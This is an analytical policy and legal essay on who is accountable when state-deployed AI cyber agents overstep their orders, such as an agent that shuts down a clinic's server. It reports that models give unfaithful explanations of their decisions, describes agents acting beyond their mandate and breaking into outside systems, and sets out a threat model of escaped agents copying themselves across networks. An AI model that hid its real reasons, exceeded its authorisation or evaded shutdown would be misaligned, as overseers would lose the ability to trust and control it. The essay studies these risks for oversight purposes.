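The agent's own explanation is unreliable evidence of why it acted. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible justifications that did not mention the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to questions and examined cases in which the hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using the hint only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. Those models are old, but Mythos 5's invalid arguments for attacking a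 real software project suggest that the problem persists.

Asking the agent afterwards why it acted is even less reliable. The copy that acted may no longer be running, in which case a new copy would read the log and write an explanation that fits it. People also misreport their motives, but an investigator can at least question the person who made the decision.

With the log, investigators can run a better test by replaying the decision with one fact changed, as researchers did with Mythos 5. For example, they could label the records as a clinic's live database. If the agent recommends a shutdown about as often with the label as without it, its supposed belief that the records were test data probably did not cause the decision.

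### Inspectors and courts

Inspectors are often best placed to use such a log, because they can examine an operation without waiting for a complaint. In the United States, the Pentagon's inspector general can investigate the department's cyber units. The Secretary of Defense may block an investigation on national security grounds but must tell Congress. Inspectors can recommend discipline but not impose it, and their independence depends on politics. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

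Courts have more power but can rarely use it here. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for its employees' negligence, but it excludes injuries suffered abroad. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that this exclusion applies even if the mistake was made in the United States. A foreign clinic would therefore have no claim under the Act. Federal employees are also generally immune from personal negligence claims over their official work.

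Secrecy also makes accountability harder. The CIA seized Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen, in a case of mistaken identity and held him for months. His lawsuit failed in 2007 because the courts accepted that hearing it would expose state secrets. Britain has a special tribunal that can examine secret evidence, and a claimant does not have to prove that an agency targeted them. But if the claim fails, the tribunal usually doesn't reveal whether there was any operation.

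A court martial could try an operator or commander for neglect of duty without a claim from a victim, but only if the military brought the case.

### The 48-hour notice to Congress

Committees of the legislature can question the officials who approved an operation, and they control the budget. To do either, they have to know about it. Section 395 of title 10 of the US Code requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the armed services and appropriations committees of any "sensitive military cyber operation" within 48 hours after it. According to the text in GovInfo's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, an operation counts only if it meets all these conditions:

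- The US armed forces carry it out.
- They intend a cyber effect against a foreign terrorist organisation or a country, including the country's proxy forces, and the United States is not in publicly acknowledged hostilities with that target.
- It has a medium or high estimate of side effects, intelligence gain or loss, political retaliation or unwanted detection, or it actually results in medium or high side effects. The Secretary may also decide that other operations are sensitive enough to report.

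The reference to actual results is useful for overseeing agents because it covers harm that no planner expected. But a ransomware group is not a country and is usually not a terrorist organisation. On the most natural reading, the military would not have to report the clinic's shutdown under section 395, however badly the patients suffered, unless the group was working as a state's proxy. The section also exempts covert action, which the president must report to the intelligence committees under other law. Section 395 would not apply to a private company in the August 2026 programme, because the company is not part of the armed forces.

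Section 396 might fill part of the gap. If a military department has approved a cyber capability for use as a weapon under international law, the section requires notice within 48 hours of its use as one. The requirement is not limited to operations against countries and terrorists, so if the Army had approved the agents as a weapon, their use against criminals would have to be reported. The military could avoid giving notice by classifying the agents as ordinary software.

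Timing weakens the duty further. If the 48 hours run from the end of the whole operation, a notifiable 72-hour operation that causes its worst harm in hour 10 need not be reported until hour 120, more than four and a half days after the harm. Surveillance alone would probably never trigger section 395, because copying data is not normally a cyber "effect". Ali (2019) argued in *The Bloody Nose* that the section would also leave oversight unchanged for some operations that prepare a network for a later conventional attack. Congress rewrote the section's definition of a notifiable operation in 2021, but it still depends on an intended effect, so an agent that enters a network and waits may well fall outside it.

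The Secretary must also brief the defence committees more broadly every quarter on military cyber operations, including clandestine ones, according to the text on GovInfo. These briefings cover some of what the notices miss, so the committees could hear about the clinic, though perhaps three months late and as one item among many.

### The 2026 and 2027 defence acts

Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year since 1961, and now uses it for much of its AI policy. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal 2026. Several could apply to a cyber agent, but most have a gap where it matters:

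- *Model assessment.* A Pentagon team must finish a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and assess every "major" system by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. A powerful cyber agent with a dozen operators would not qualify.
- *Waivers for autonomous weapons.* The Pentagon must tell Congress within 30 days if it waives Directive 3000.09. The directive has exempted cyber capabilities, so a cyber agent needs no waiver. A June 2026 presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, which could have closed this gap if the update removed the exemption.
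- *Advanced AI.* A steering committee of senior officials must report by 31 January 2027 on how the Pentagon should govern advanced AI. It has no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by 30 June that it had met, or even that the Pentagon had set it up by the April deadline.

The act's wider security requirement calls for a policy that covers all AI systems the Pentagon uses and addresses risks such as jailbreaks and poisoned data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). This policy would help keep an adversary from taking over an agent, but it would not establish who is accountable for a mistake the agent makes on its own.

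Drafts of the fiscal 2027 act came closer to doing so. A subcommittee draft from May, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would create a central programme for reporting AI incidents in the Pentagon. Incidents would include near misses and any case in which an AI system "operates outside approved safety, legal, or mission guardrails", which would clearly cover the clinic's shutdown. After the most serious incidents, the Pentagon would have to write a plan to fix the problem and confirm that any fixes were in place before using the system again.

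The programme is better suited to preventing future mistakes than to holding anyone accountable for the clinic incident. It would protect people who report in good faith, as aviation reporting programmes do, because staff who fear punishment keep quiet. Congress would receive just an annual report of numbers and trends, so the committees might see the incident only as part of a total.

According to Basumallik and colleagues, the House draft would also require procedures to identify the human commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending an autonomous system's use of force. This would put into law the idea of making offices answerable in advance. It is unclear whether shutting down a criminal's server counts as a "use of force", so Congress would need to mention cyber operations explicitly.

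By July, a Senate panel had approved more detailed rules on autonomous weapons in the Senate's version (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). A provision by Senator Mark Kelly would keep humans in charge of lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026), but it would rarely affect cyber operations, because most are not lethal. A separate bipartisan bill from October would direct the Pentagon to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, 2026).

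The 2027 act was not yet law when the final text came out on 8 December 2026. Williams (2026) reported in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* that the House had passed its own version in July by 216 votes to 212. The compromise text still needed votes in both chambers. *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* described the two chambers as "on different paths", because the Senate wanted to combine the act with other bills, including one to keep the government funded. At that point, the draft provisions showed what some members of Congress wanted but did not bind the Pentagon.

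### When the victim never finds out

In October 2015 a US aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a Taliban-held building. Hospital staff telephoned officials during the attack, and the charity publicly demanded an independent inquiry. It did not get one, but the following April the US military published its own investigation and announced that it had disciplined 16 people, none of whom faced criminal charges.

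The clinic's staff would see only that a server had stopped responding. They would probably suspect a technical fault or the criminals, and nobody would ask the state for an explanation. Anyone inside the state who knew the truth would have a strong reason to keep quiet. The officials would still be formally accountable, but only to people who also knew the secret.

Secret oversight has a poor record when officials mislead their overseers. In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden publicly asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "not wittingly". Wyden knew from classified briefings that this was wrong but could not say so. The public learned the truth that June from documents Edward Snowden leaked.

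A state can reduce this problem without revealing the operation. An inspector could check every server a month after its shutdown to find out who else had relied on it. Checking 40 servers is a small job, and the inspector would not have to rely on the unit's own account of its success. The inspector could also publish how many operations had exceeded their mandates, without naming them. In Britain, the commissioner who oversees the intelligence agencies' use of surveillance powers must tell a person about a serious error that affected them, if doing so is in the public interest. The commissioner has to weigh the harm from the error against national security, so the clinic might still not be told.

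The state could repair the harm without first disclosing its role. The agents copied the server before shutting it down, so the state has the clinic's records and could return them through the hosting company or the national cyber centre. It could delete its own copy once investigators no longer needed it. This would restore the patients' treatment sooner than any lawsuit. However, it would not make anyone accountable, and a state that could quietly repair its mistakes might take less care to avoid them.

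### Eight proposed safeguards

In August 2026 a contributor from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy set out eight safeguards in Just Security for private companies that might use AI agents in the new US programme against foreign criminals. The contributor argued that the summer's incidents were warnings that did little damage, and that similar failures in a real operation could harm bystanders or provoke another state.

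| Safeguard | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Test the agents on realistic, secure cyber ranges | Necessary, but an agent may behave differently if it suspects a test |
| Have senior officials certify that a system is fit, and political leaders that its use is appropriate, and notify Congress of each decision with reasons | Very useful, because it identifies who must answer before anything goes wrong |
| Monitor the agents in real time | Useful where the operator keeps a connection and staff can act on alerts |
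| Build in ways to constrain or stop them, and train operators to use these | Essential, with the same dependence on a connection |
| Keep detailed, timely, tamper-proof logs | Essential, since every inquiry depends on them |
| Limit targets to those where the benefit clearly outweighs the risk | Sensible, but the officials who want the operation would judge the balance |
| Increase penalties for companies that break their contracts or act negligently or recklessly | Useful only if somebody discovers the breach |
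| Report operations that exceed their limits to Congress, with as much public disclosure as possible | Very useful, because section 395 does not cover companies |

Tougher penalties could undermine the reporting rule, because a company that reports its own mistake would be giving evidence against itself. The programme could avoid this by punishing concealment much more heavily than errors that companies report promptly. Officials who certify one agent after another may also come to treat certification as paperwork. The proposal rightly requires them to notify Congress of refusals as well as approvals, which would let the committees see if no agents are being refused and ask why.

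The proposal includes no duty to find, inform or compensate the people an operation harms. It also relies on the programme's own officials to pass on reports that an agent exceeded its mandate, so an independent inspector should receive the logs directly. Its scope is also narrow. If these rules applied only to companies, the government could avoid them by having its own staff run the same agents against the same servers.

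## State responsibility and rules between states

The clinic could not sue the US government over the shutdown, but the clinic's government may have a claim against whichever state sent the agents. *State responsibility* is a state's liability under international law for wrongful conduct attributed to it. It is separate from the blame of individual officials, and a state can be responsible even if they all acted in good faith.

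The main statement of the rules is *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. A claim must show that the conduct counts as the state's own and that it breaches an obligation the state owes. A state can't defend an act on the ground that its own law permitted it. A US presidential memorandum can therefore authorise a company to enter a foreign server without making the entry lawful under international law.

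### When conduct counts as the state's own

Four of the articles matter most for cyber operations:

- *Article 4* covers state organs, such as armies, intelligence services and police forces.
- *Article 5* covers people and bodies that are not organs but have power under the state's law to exercise governmental authority, while they are using that power.
- *Article 7* applies to both of these groups. Their official acts still count as the state's when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions.
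- *Article 8* covers private persons who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

*The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, a report by Chinese and European lawyers (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a military officer who, without permission, uses official systems to disable another country's power grid. The state is responsible for this act, but would not be if the officer had broken into a system purely for private gain.

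Article 8 is the most disputed. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for abuses by the Nicaraguan contras merely because it had funded, trained and armed them. Responsibility required "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later used a looser test, under which a state can be responsible if it supports an organised armed group and helps plan its activities. Some lawyers want to apply this test to hackers, but Chen and colleagues think it is too early to treat the test as law for cyber operations. A state is not responsible for hackers' operations merely because it pays them, gives them tools or tolerates them.

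Governments generally accept that the rules of state responsibility apply online. CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, collects their positions. Australia's position closely follows the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility. Brazil argued in 2021 that customary rules apply because there are no special rules for cyberspace.

### Is an agent a tool or an organ?

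No state is known to have made an AI agent one of its organs by law. Chen and colleagues explain that international law can also treat a person or body as an organ without that legal status if it depends completely on the state and has no operational autonomy. But they describe organs as natural or legal persons, so this rule probably doesn't cover an AI agent, which is neither. Article 8 also covers only persons. On an ordinary reading, the agent is a tool, like a missile, and responsibility depends on the conduct of whoever deployed it.

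Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that existing frameworks assume human control, so responsibility becomes harder to determine when an agent picks targets or escalates by itself. Autonomy does make responsibility harder to prove, but the legal rule for attributing conduct to a state is less of a problem when a state organ launched the agent. If a military's agent enters a server outside its orders, the launch was still the state's act and the entry is a consequence of it. Treating the agent itself as an organ would lead to the same result under Article 7, which covers organs that exceed their authority.

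Autonomy matters more for deciding whether a state breached an obligation than for attributing the act to it, because some obligations depend on what the state intended or could foresee. The International Law Blog (2026) adds that AI tools can model how damage spreads between connected systems. A state with such a tool would find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the damage.

The answer can change when a company runs the agents:

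| Who runs the agents | They stay on the 40 servers | One enters a 41st server by itself |
|---|---|---|
| The military, an intelligence service or the police | The state's conduct | The state's conduct |
| A company with legal power to exercise governmental authority | The state's conduct | The state's conduct |
| A company that merely follows the state's instructions | The state's conduct | Usually not, unless the state had effective control |
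| Criminals whom the state tolerates | Not the state's conduct | Not the state's conduct |

A company in the August 2026 US programme probably belongs in the second row. Disrupting foreign criminals under federal direction looks like an exercise of public power, and Chen and colleagues accept that a state can confer such power by executive order or contract. The United States would then be responsible for the 41st server even though the company had broken its rules. But the US government might argue that its officials make every decision and the company only carries them out. That argument would help it show that it had not handed over "inherently governmental" functions, and would move the company to the third row. *Sovereignty, Intervention, and Autonomous Cyber Capabilities*, an article by the lawyer Michael Schmitt, likewise lists private security firms among the groups that Article 8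 can cover.

The Commission's commentary explains the exception in the third row. A state that gives lawful instructions doesn't generally accept the risk that a contractor will carry them out unlawfully, but if it has effective control, it remains responsible even when the contractor ignores an instruction. A vague order such as "stop this ransomware group" exposes the state to more responsibility, because it covers almost anything an agent does against the group. A state that watches a contractor's agents and can stop them is also more likely to have effective control than one that chooses not to watch, so Article 8 gives a state that wants deniability a reason to avoid oversight.

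### Finding out who did it

Chen and colleagues distinguish *legal attribution*, which determines whether conduct counts as a state's own, from technical and political attribution. *Technical attribution* uses forensic evidence to establish where an operation came from and how it worked. *Political attribution* is a government's public accusation. Neither establishes legal attribution. For example, Anthropic linked the 2025 espionage campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group but did not establish whether the group was a state organ, a contractor or something more loosely tied to the state.

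In the ransomware case, investigators might trace the shutdown to a rented machine and then to a company. The clinic's government would still need the contract, or other evidence of the company's relationship with the state. The best evidence would be the operation's log, which the state holds.

AI agents also make the forensic work harder. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy notes that they could imitate another group's language and working hours, although that group's deeper habits would be harder to copy. The simplified Chinese in the messages recovered in Taiwan is therefore weaker evidence than it once would have been.

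The Commission's articles contain no rules of evidence, and the Chinese and European members of Chen's group disagree about the burden of proof. The Chinese lawyers think the accusing state should generally produce the evidence in any dispute between states. The Europeans would limit a formal burden of proof to courts and similar bodies, but would still expect an accuser to give some support for its claim. The disagreement matters because few cyber disputes reach a court. A government that retaliates against the wrong state may itself commit a wrongful act.

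### The ransomware operation in peacetime

If the clinic's government can prove who sent the agents, it must still show a breach. Its most obvious argument is that the agents violated its *sovereignty*, its authority over its own territory. The server's owners were criminals, but that doesn't defeat the claim, because sovereignty belongs to the country.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) is the best-known study of how existing law applies to cyber operations. International lawyers wrote it at CCDCOE's invitation, and it doesn't bind states. They agreed that an operation can violate sovereignty if it causes physical damage or a loss of function that requires repair, but disagreed about less serious effects. A shutdown that the owner can reverse with a restart might therefore be lawful, while one that leaves a clinic's database unusable probably isn't.

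States disagree about when a cyber operation violates sovereignty. Britain has maintained since 2018 that there is no separate rule of sovereignty for cyber operations, so an operation is unlawful only if it breaches another rule, such as the ban on coercing another state in its own affairs. France claimed in 2019 that any state cyberattack on its systems violates its sovereignty. The African Union went further in 2024, taking the position that any unauthorised access to a state's systems violates that state's sovereignty. Copying a server could therefore be lawful under Britain's view but not under the African Union's.

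*Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* (Haataja, 2024), a paper for the Australian Army Research Centre, finds that autonomy raises few new legal questions but makes violations more likely, because AI can have unintended effects. For example, an agent that chooses its own route might pass through a country that nobody considered. Most of the Tallinn Manual experts thought that a state can violate sovereignty without intending to, so on that view the agent's mistake would be no defence.

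The state could avoid most of this by getting the three countries' consent, but consent protects it only within the limits they set. Permission to disable a criminal server would probably not extend to a clinic's records. Consent is particularly important for the US programme because the White House presents the programme's operations as law enforcement. That helps under the US law against hacking but makes matters worse under international law, where one state may not enforce its laws on another's territory without permission.

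The UN Charter also prohibits the *use of force* between states. To decide whether a cyber operation counts as force, most lawyers compare its scale and effects with those of a physical attack. Stuxnet, which wrecked centrifuges, probably was a use of force, while cancelling a week of appointments probably would not be. If patients died because the shutdown removed information their doctors needed, the clinic's government would have a serious argument that the operation was a use of force. The argument would be weaker if nobody could have foreseen the deaths. France and the Netherlands have left open the possibility that grave harm without physical damage could count as force.

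Each of the three countries may also have had a duty. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships. States may not knowingly let others use their territory to harm another state. Lawyers call the related duty to take reasonable preventive measures *due diligence*. Chatham House (2026) includes it among the rules relevant to hackers who work for states, but stresses that international law's ability to constrain them has important limits. Some governments doubt that due diligence is binding in cyberspace.

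The due diligence duty would apply to a host country only if it knew about the ransomware servers, so the sending state has good reason to notify it first. If the host can act but refuses, the sending state may be able to take *countermeasures*, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make a wrongdoer comply. The sending state would generally have to demand action first and, as far as possible, choose reversible measures, so shutting a server down would be easier to justify than deleting its contents. Due diligence also partly addresses the lack of state responsibility for contractors, because a state that ignores what a company does from its territory may be responsible for its own failure to act.

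The sending state might also try to excuse what happened at the clinic:

- *Force majeure* covers an unforeseen event or irresistible force that makes it impossible to comply. A state can't rely on it if it caused the situation or accepted the risk. After the agents' break-ins of summer 2026, it would be hard to argue that a state hadn't accepted the risk of an agent going too far.
- *Necessity* requires a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest, and no other way to protect it. Ransomware might create such a danger in an extreme case, but that would rarely make it necessary to switch off a clinic's server without asking.

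If the claim succeeds, the state owes full reparation. It should return the records, pay for any remaining financial losses, and acknowledge the breach or apologise if that isn't enough.

### The same operation in wartime

The law of armed conflict does not govern an ordinary operation against criminals. If the group instead worked for an enemy in a war, and its servers carried military messages as well as the clinic's records, three principles would apply. *Distinction* means attacking only military targets. *Proportionality* prohibits excessive harm to civilians. *Precaution* means taking all feasible steps to verify the target and reduce that harm.

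Lawyers still disagree about whether data is an "object". If it isn't, the rule against attacking civilian objects doesn't directly protect civilian databases. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026), an account of an expert workshop, reports that some participants found the usual reading of "object" too narrow. A clinic's data is more clearly protected than a tax office's or a school's, because medical services have special protection, which the Tallinn experts extended to the data that medical units depend on.

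Under the principle of precaution, the "stop and ask" rule would be close to a legal duty, because attackers must suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target has special protection. Treaties don't specify whether that protection is apparent when only the agent has read the patient records that indicate it. The safer answer is that it is, since otherwise a commander could avoid the duty by arranging not to hear from the agent.

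The Lieber Institute explains that a fast operation allows fewer feasible precautions, so it may be reasonable for commanders to accept an AI system's output without checking it. But participants worried that people would skip checks out of habit, and noted that existing tests often can't show whether a system is reliable. In an operation that lasts 72 hours, an officer would usually have time to check a shutdown.

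States that are party to a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions must also review the legality of new weapons before using them. Tattersall and Copeland (2021), in *Reviewing Autonomous Cyber Capabilities*, argue that lawyers can review a cyber agent even if they can't predict its method, as long as its effects are predictable or someone can limit them. An ECHOTRIBBLE agent with permission to "neutralize" whatever it finds might not meet this standard, but one with a single tested shutdown function and a fixed list of servers would be more likely to. Tattersall and Copeland add that autonomous cyber software is unlikely to report back after an operation, so reviewers would have to rely on test data.

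### Could an escaped agent cause a catastrophe?

These rules assume that a state can still stop the conduct and repair the damage. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that an agent could escape that kind of control altogether. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. States will be able to build agents that carry out a whole cyber operation without humans.
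2. They have strong reasons to build them and aim them at electricity, fuel and water.
3. Competition will push them to deploy such agents before testing them fully.
4. An agent could escape, either during an operation or from the place where its developers are working on it.
5. It could then copy itself across many networks, so that nobody could be sure of having removed it.
6. Military cyber agents are therefore a credible path to catastrophe, by which they mean enormous losses from an event whose probability is low or unknown.

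Dubber and Lazar's June 2025 claim about capability has held up well. They thought AI tools could handle every stage of an attack except the last, in which an agent decides what to do with its access. GPT-6.2 Astra has since broken into the Zero Energy network without help, although nobody was defending it.

Support for the claim about motives is more mixed. Attacks on infrastructure can put pressure on an enemy, and US agencies reported in 2024 that a Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, had hidden in American infrastructure networks to prepare for a possible conflict. Dubber and Lazar also suggest that a small state might want a "cyber dead hand", an agent that retaliates automatically if an attack kills the country's leaders. But a deterrent works only if the enemy knows about it, and Dubber and Lazar observe that revealing a software weakness destroys its value. A government could announce the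 agent without revealing how it works, but rivals might not believe the announcement.

In OpenAI's July 2026 tests, agents broke into Hugging Face, which supports the claim about escape. But the agents did not set up independent copies of themselves there, and they stopped when staff ended the runs.

The argument is weakest on whether an agent could copy itself to other machines. Dubber and Lazar contrast a rogue agent with a rogue drone, which soon runs out of fuel. Sceptics answer that large models are hard to move unnoticed. Dubber and Lazar reply that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large companies without being detected in time, and that an agent could put full copies only on idle, powerful machines. That shows how a model might be moved, but running one for months on hijacked machines is harder, since the owners may notice the missing capacity or the electricity bill.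 Dubber and Lazar concede that a model spread over many machines would be slow, but they think this is an engineering problem that well-resourced states could solve within a few years.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy thinks an escaped agent would have to obtain computing power, keep its goals from drifting and defeat any shutdown mechanism. It thinks that early escaped agents might not last and that authorities might keep later ones in check as they do criminals, but it does not rule out a worse outcome.

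Another objection is that agents are too fragile to survive unfamiliar situations without human help. Dubber and Lazar reply that network traffic follows exact formats, which makes it easier to interpret than a battlefield. They also point to WannaCry and NotPetya, two simple programs that caused more than $14 billion of damage in 2017. Those examples show that software can be destructive without being intelligent, but they don't show that an agent could survive for years.

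The argument shows that the danger is credible, but not that it is likely. A credible danger is still enough to justify several of the recommendations, such as separating the networks that run infrastructure and keeping manual controls and offline backups, because these measures also help against ordinary attacks.

### Accidental effects on nuclear command systems

The institute also describes a faster way an agent could cause disaster, even if it doesn't survive for long. Nuclear forces rely on satellites and networks that sometimes also serve conventional forces. During a crisis, a state might send agents to disrupt a rival's conventional military communications, and one of them might enter a connected system that carries nuclear warnings or orders. If the rival detected the agent but couldn't tell its purpose, it might fear that a first strike was coming. A Russian missile takes about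 25 minutes to reach the United States, so leaders who fear losing their weapons may have little time to investigate.

The institute argues that agents increase this risk because they make operations against military systems cheaper and therefore more frequent, which creates more chances for an accident, and because their failures are harder to predict than those of ordinary malware. It is most concerned about intrusions by states that know little about a rival's nuclear networks, and by criminals or escaped agents, whose actions the targeted state might blame on another government.

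Cyber operations have so far rarely led to wider conflict, and no state treated NotPetya as grounds for war. The institute therefore expects states to find a way to de-escalate after attacks on civilian systems, which leave them more time to respond. It also cites US commanders who judged the cyber threat to current US nuclear command systems "fairly minimal", largely because the systems are old and poorly connected. Modernisation will connect them to more networks, so this protection is likely to weaken.

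### What UN talks have reached, and what EU law leaves out

UN talks have produced broad agreement but few new obligations, and no treaty on AI agents. States accept that international law applies to their conduct in cyberspace, and in 2015 they endorsed 11 voluntary norms. Under one of them, a state should not conduct cyber activity that breaches its legal obligations and "intentionally damages critical infrastructure". A state whose AI agent damaged a hospital by accident might not violate that norm. A round of talks collapsed in 2017, partly over self-defence and the law of armed conflict, but later groups reached agreement in 2021. In July 2025, states agreed to replace the temporary groups with a permanent forum, which was due to start work in 2026.

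The Pall Mall Process, a separate initiative, addresses the spread of commercial hacking tools, so it is relevant to contractors. Chatham House says such frameworks are adopted and enforced unevenly, though they can still put reputational pressure on states.

The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a company runs them. An agent excluded on these grounds could still come under the Act if a police force used it for ordinary law enforcement. Even then, the Act's strictest duties apply only to listed uses, such as judging the reliability of evidence, and breaking into a server isn't clearly one of them.

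### Four proposed remedies

A ban would address the danger most directly, but the institute thinks a complete one is unlikely to succeed in the near term. Years of talks have failed to ban autonomous weapons. Many governments would also be reluctant to give up some uses of cyber agents that they consider legitimate, including spying and disrupting illegal weapons programmes. Dubber and Lazar add that agents are cheap, easy to deny and hard to inspect, and that code spreads in a way that nuclear material doesn't. A ban would do little to stop criminals and might make defenders complacent.

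There is still a case for seeking international limits on autonomous cyber weapons. Csernatoni and Pawlak want the EU to press for them, backed by credible deterrence. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines reduced their use and production although the United States, Russia and China never joined, but several European countries decided in 2025 to leave it as they prepared for a possible Russian attack. A narrower ban on agents that copy themselves without limit would have better prospects. It would target the feature that makes an escaped agent so dangerous, while still allowing states to use agents to spy. Inspectors would struggle to verify compliance, but the ban would give officials and contractors a clear rule that they could refuse to break.

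*Forbidden targets* would leave the agents legal but ban their use against certain systems. The institute proposes that states promise not to use them against critical infrastructure or civilian targets, including hospitals, power grids and nuclear command systems. The European think tank interface finds the UN norms too unclear to guide conduct, so it offers a more general list of seven "red flags" for irresponsible state operations, including injury to people.

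These promises are easier to accept than a ban, and outsiders can sometimes see when a state has broken one. They work less well against accidents. Nobody knew that the clinic's records were on the ransomware server, so a promise to spare hospitals would not by itself have removed the server from the target list. Nuclear systems are harder still to protect this way, because a state can't publish a list of the networks those systems depend on without showing attackers what to target. A useful promise would therefore also require agents to stop when they find signs of a forbidden system.

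*Top-level approval* needs no treaty. The institute suggests that a president or minister approve high-risk operations, based on a written risk assessment, and Csernatoni and Pawlak also want political approval. Such approval would make clear who is accountable for a decision and might discourage reckless ones. It would not help when the assessment is wrong, and officials would probably have classed the ransomware operation as low-risk. It could still help most with the nuclear danger, if every operation against a rival's military networks counted as high-risk.

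A *US–China agreement* would involve fewer parties than a treaty, and the institute suggests that direct talks may achieve more than the UN can. Past agreements between the two countries have had mixed results. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed not to steal trade secrets through hacking. Security companies reported fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but by 2018 US officials were accusing China of breaking the deal. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that agreement doesn't cover an agent that disturbs a nuclear network by mistake.

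The most realistic first step is probably a promise to warn each other when an agent gets out of control. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed in 1971 to notify each other at once of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. Warning a rival would mean admitting to a secret operation, so governments would hesitate to do it if only a ransomware server were involved. They would have a much stronger reason if the agent were near nuclear systems. They would also need a crisis line that someone answers. Washington and Moscow extended theirs to cyber incidents in 2013, but in 2024 the Kremlin indicated that it was not in use.
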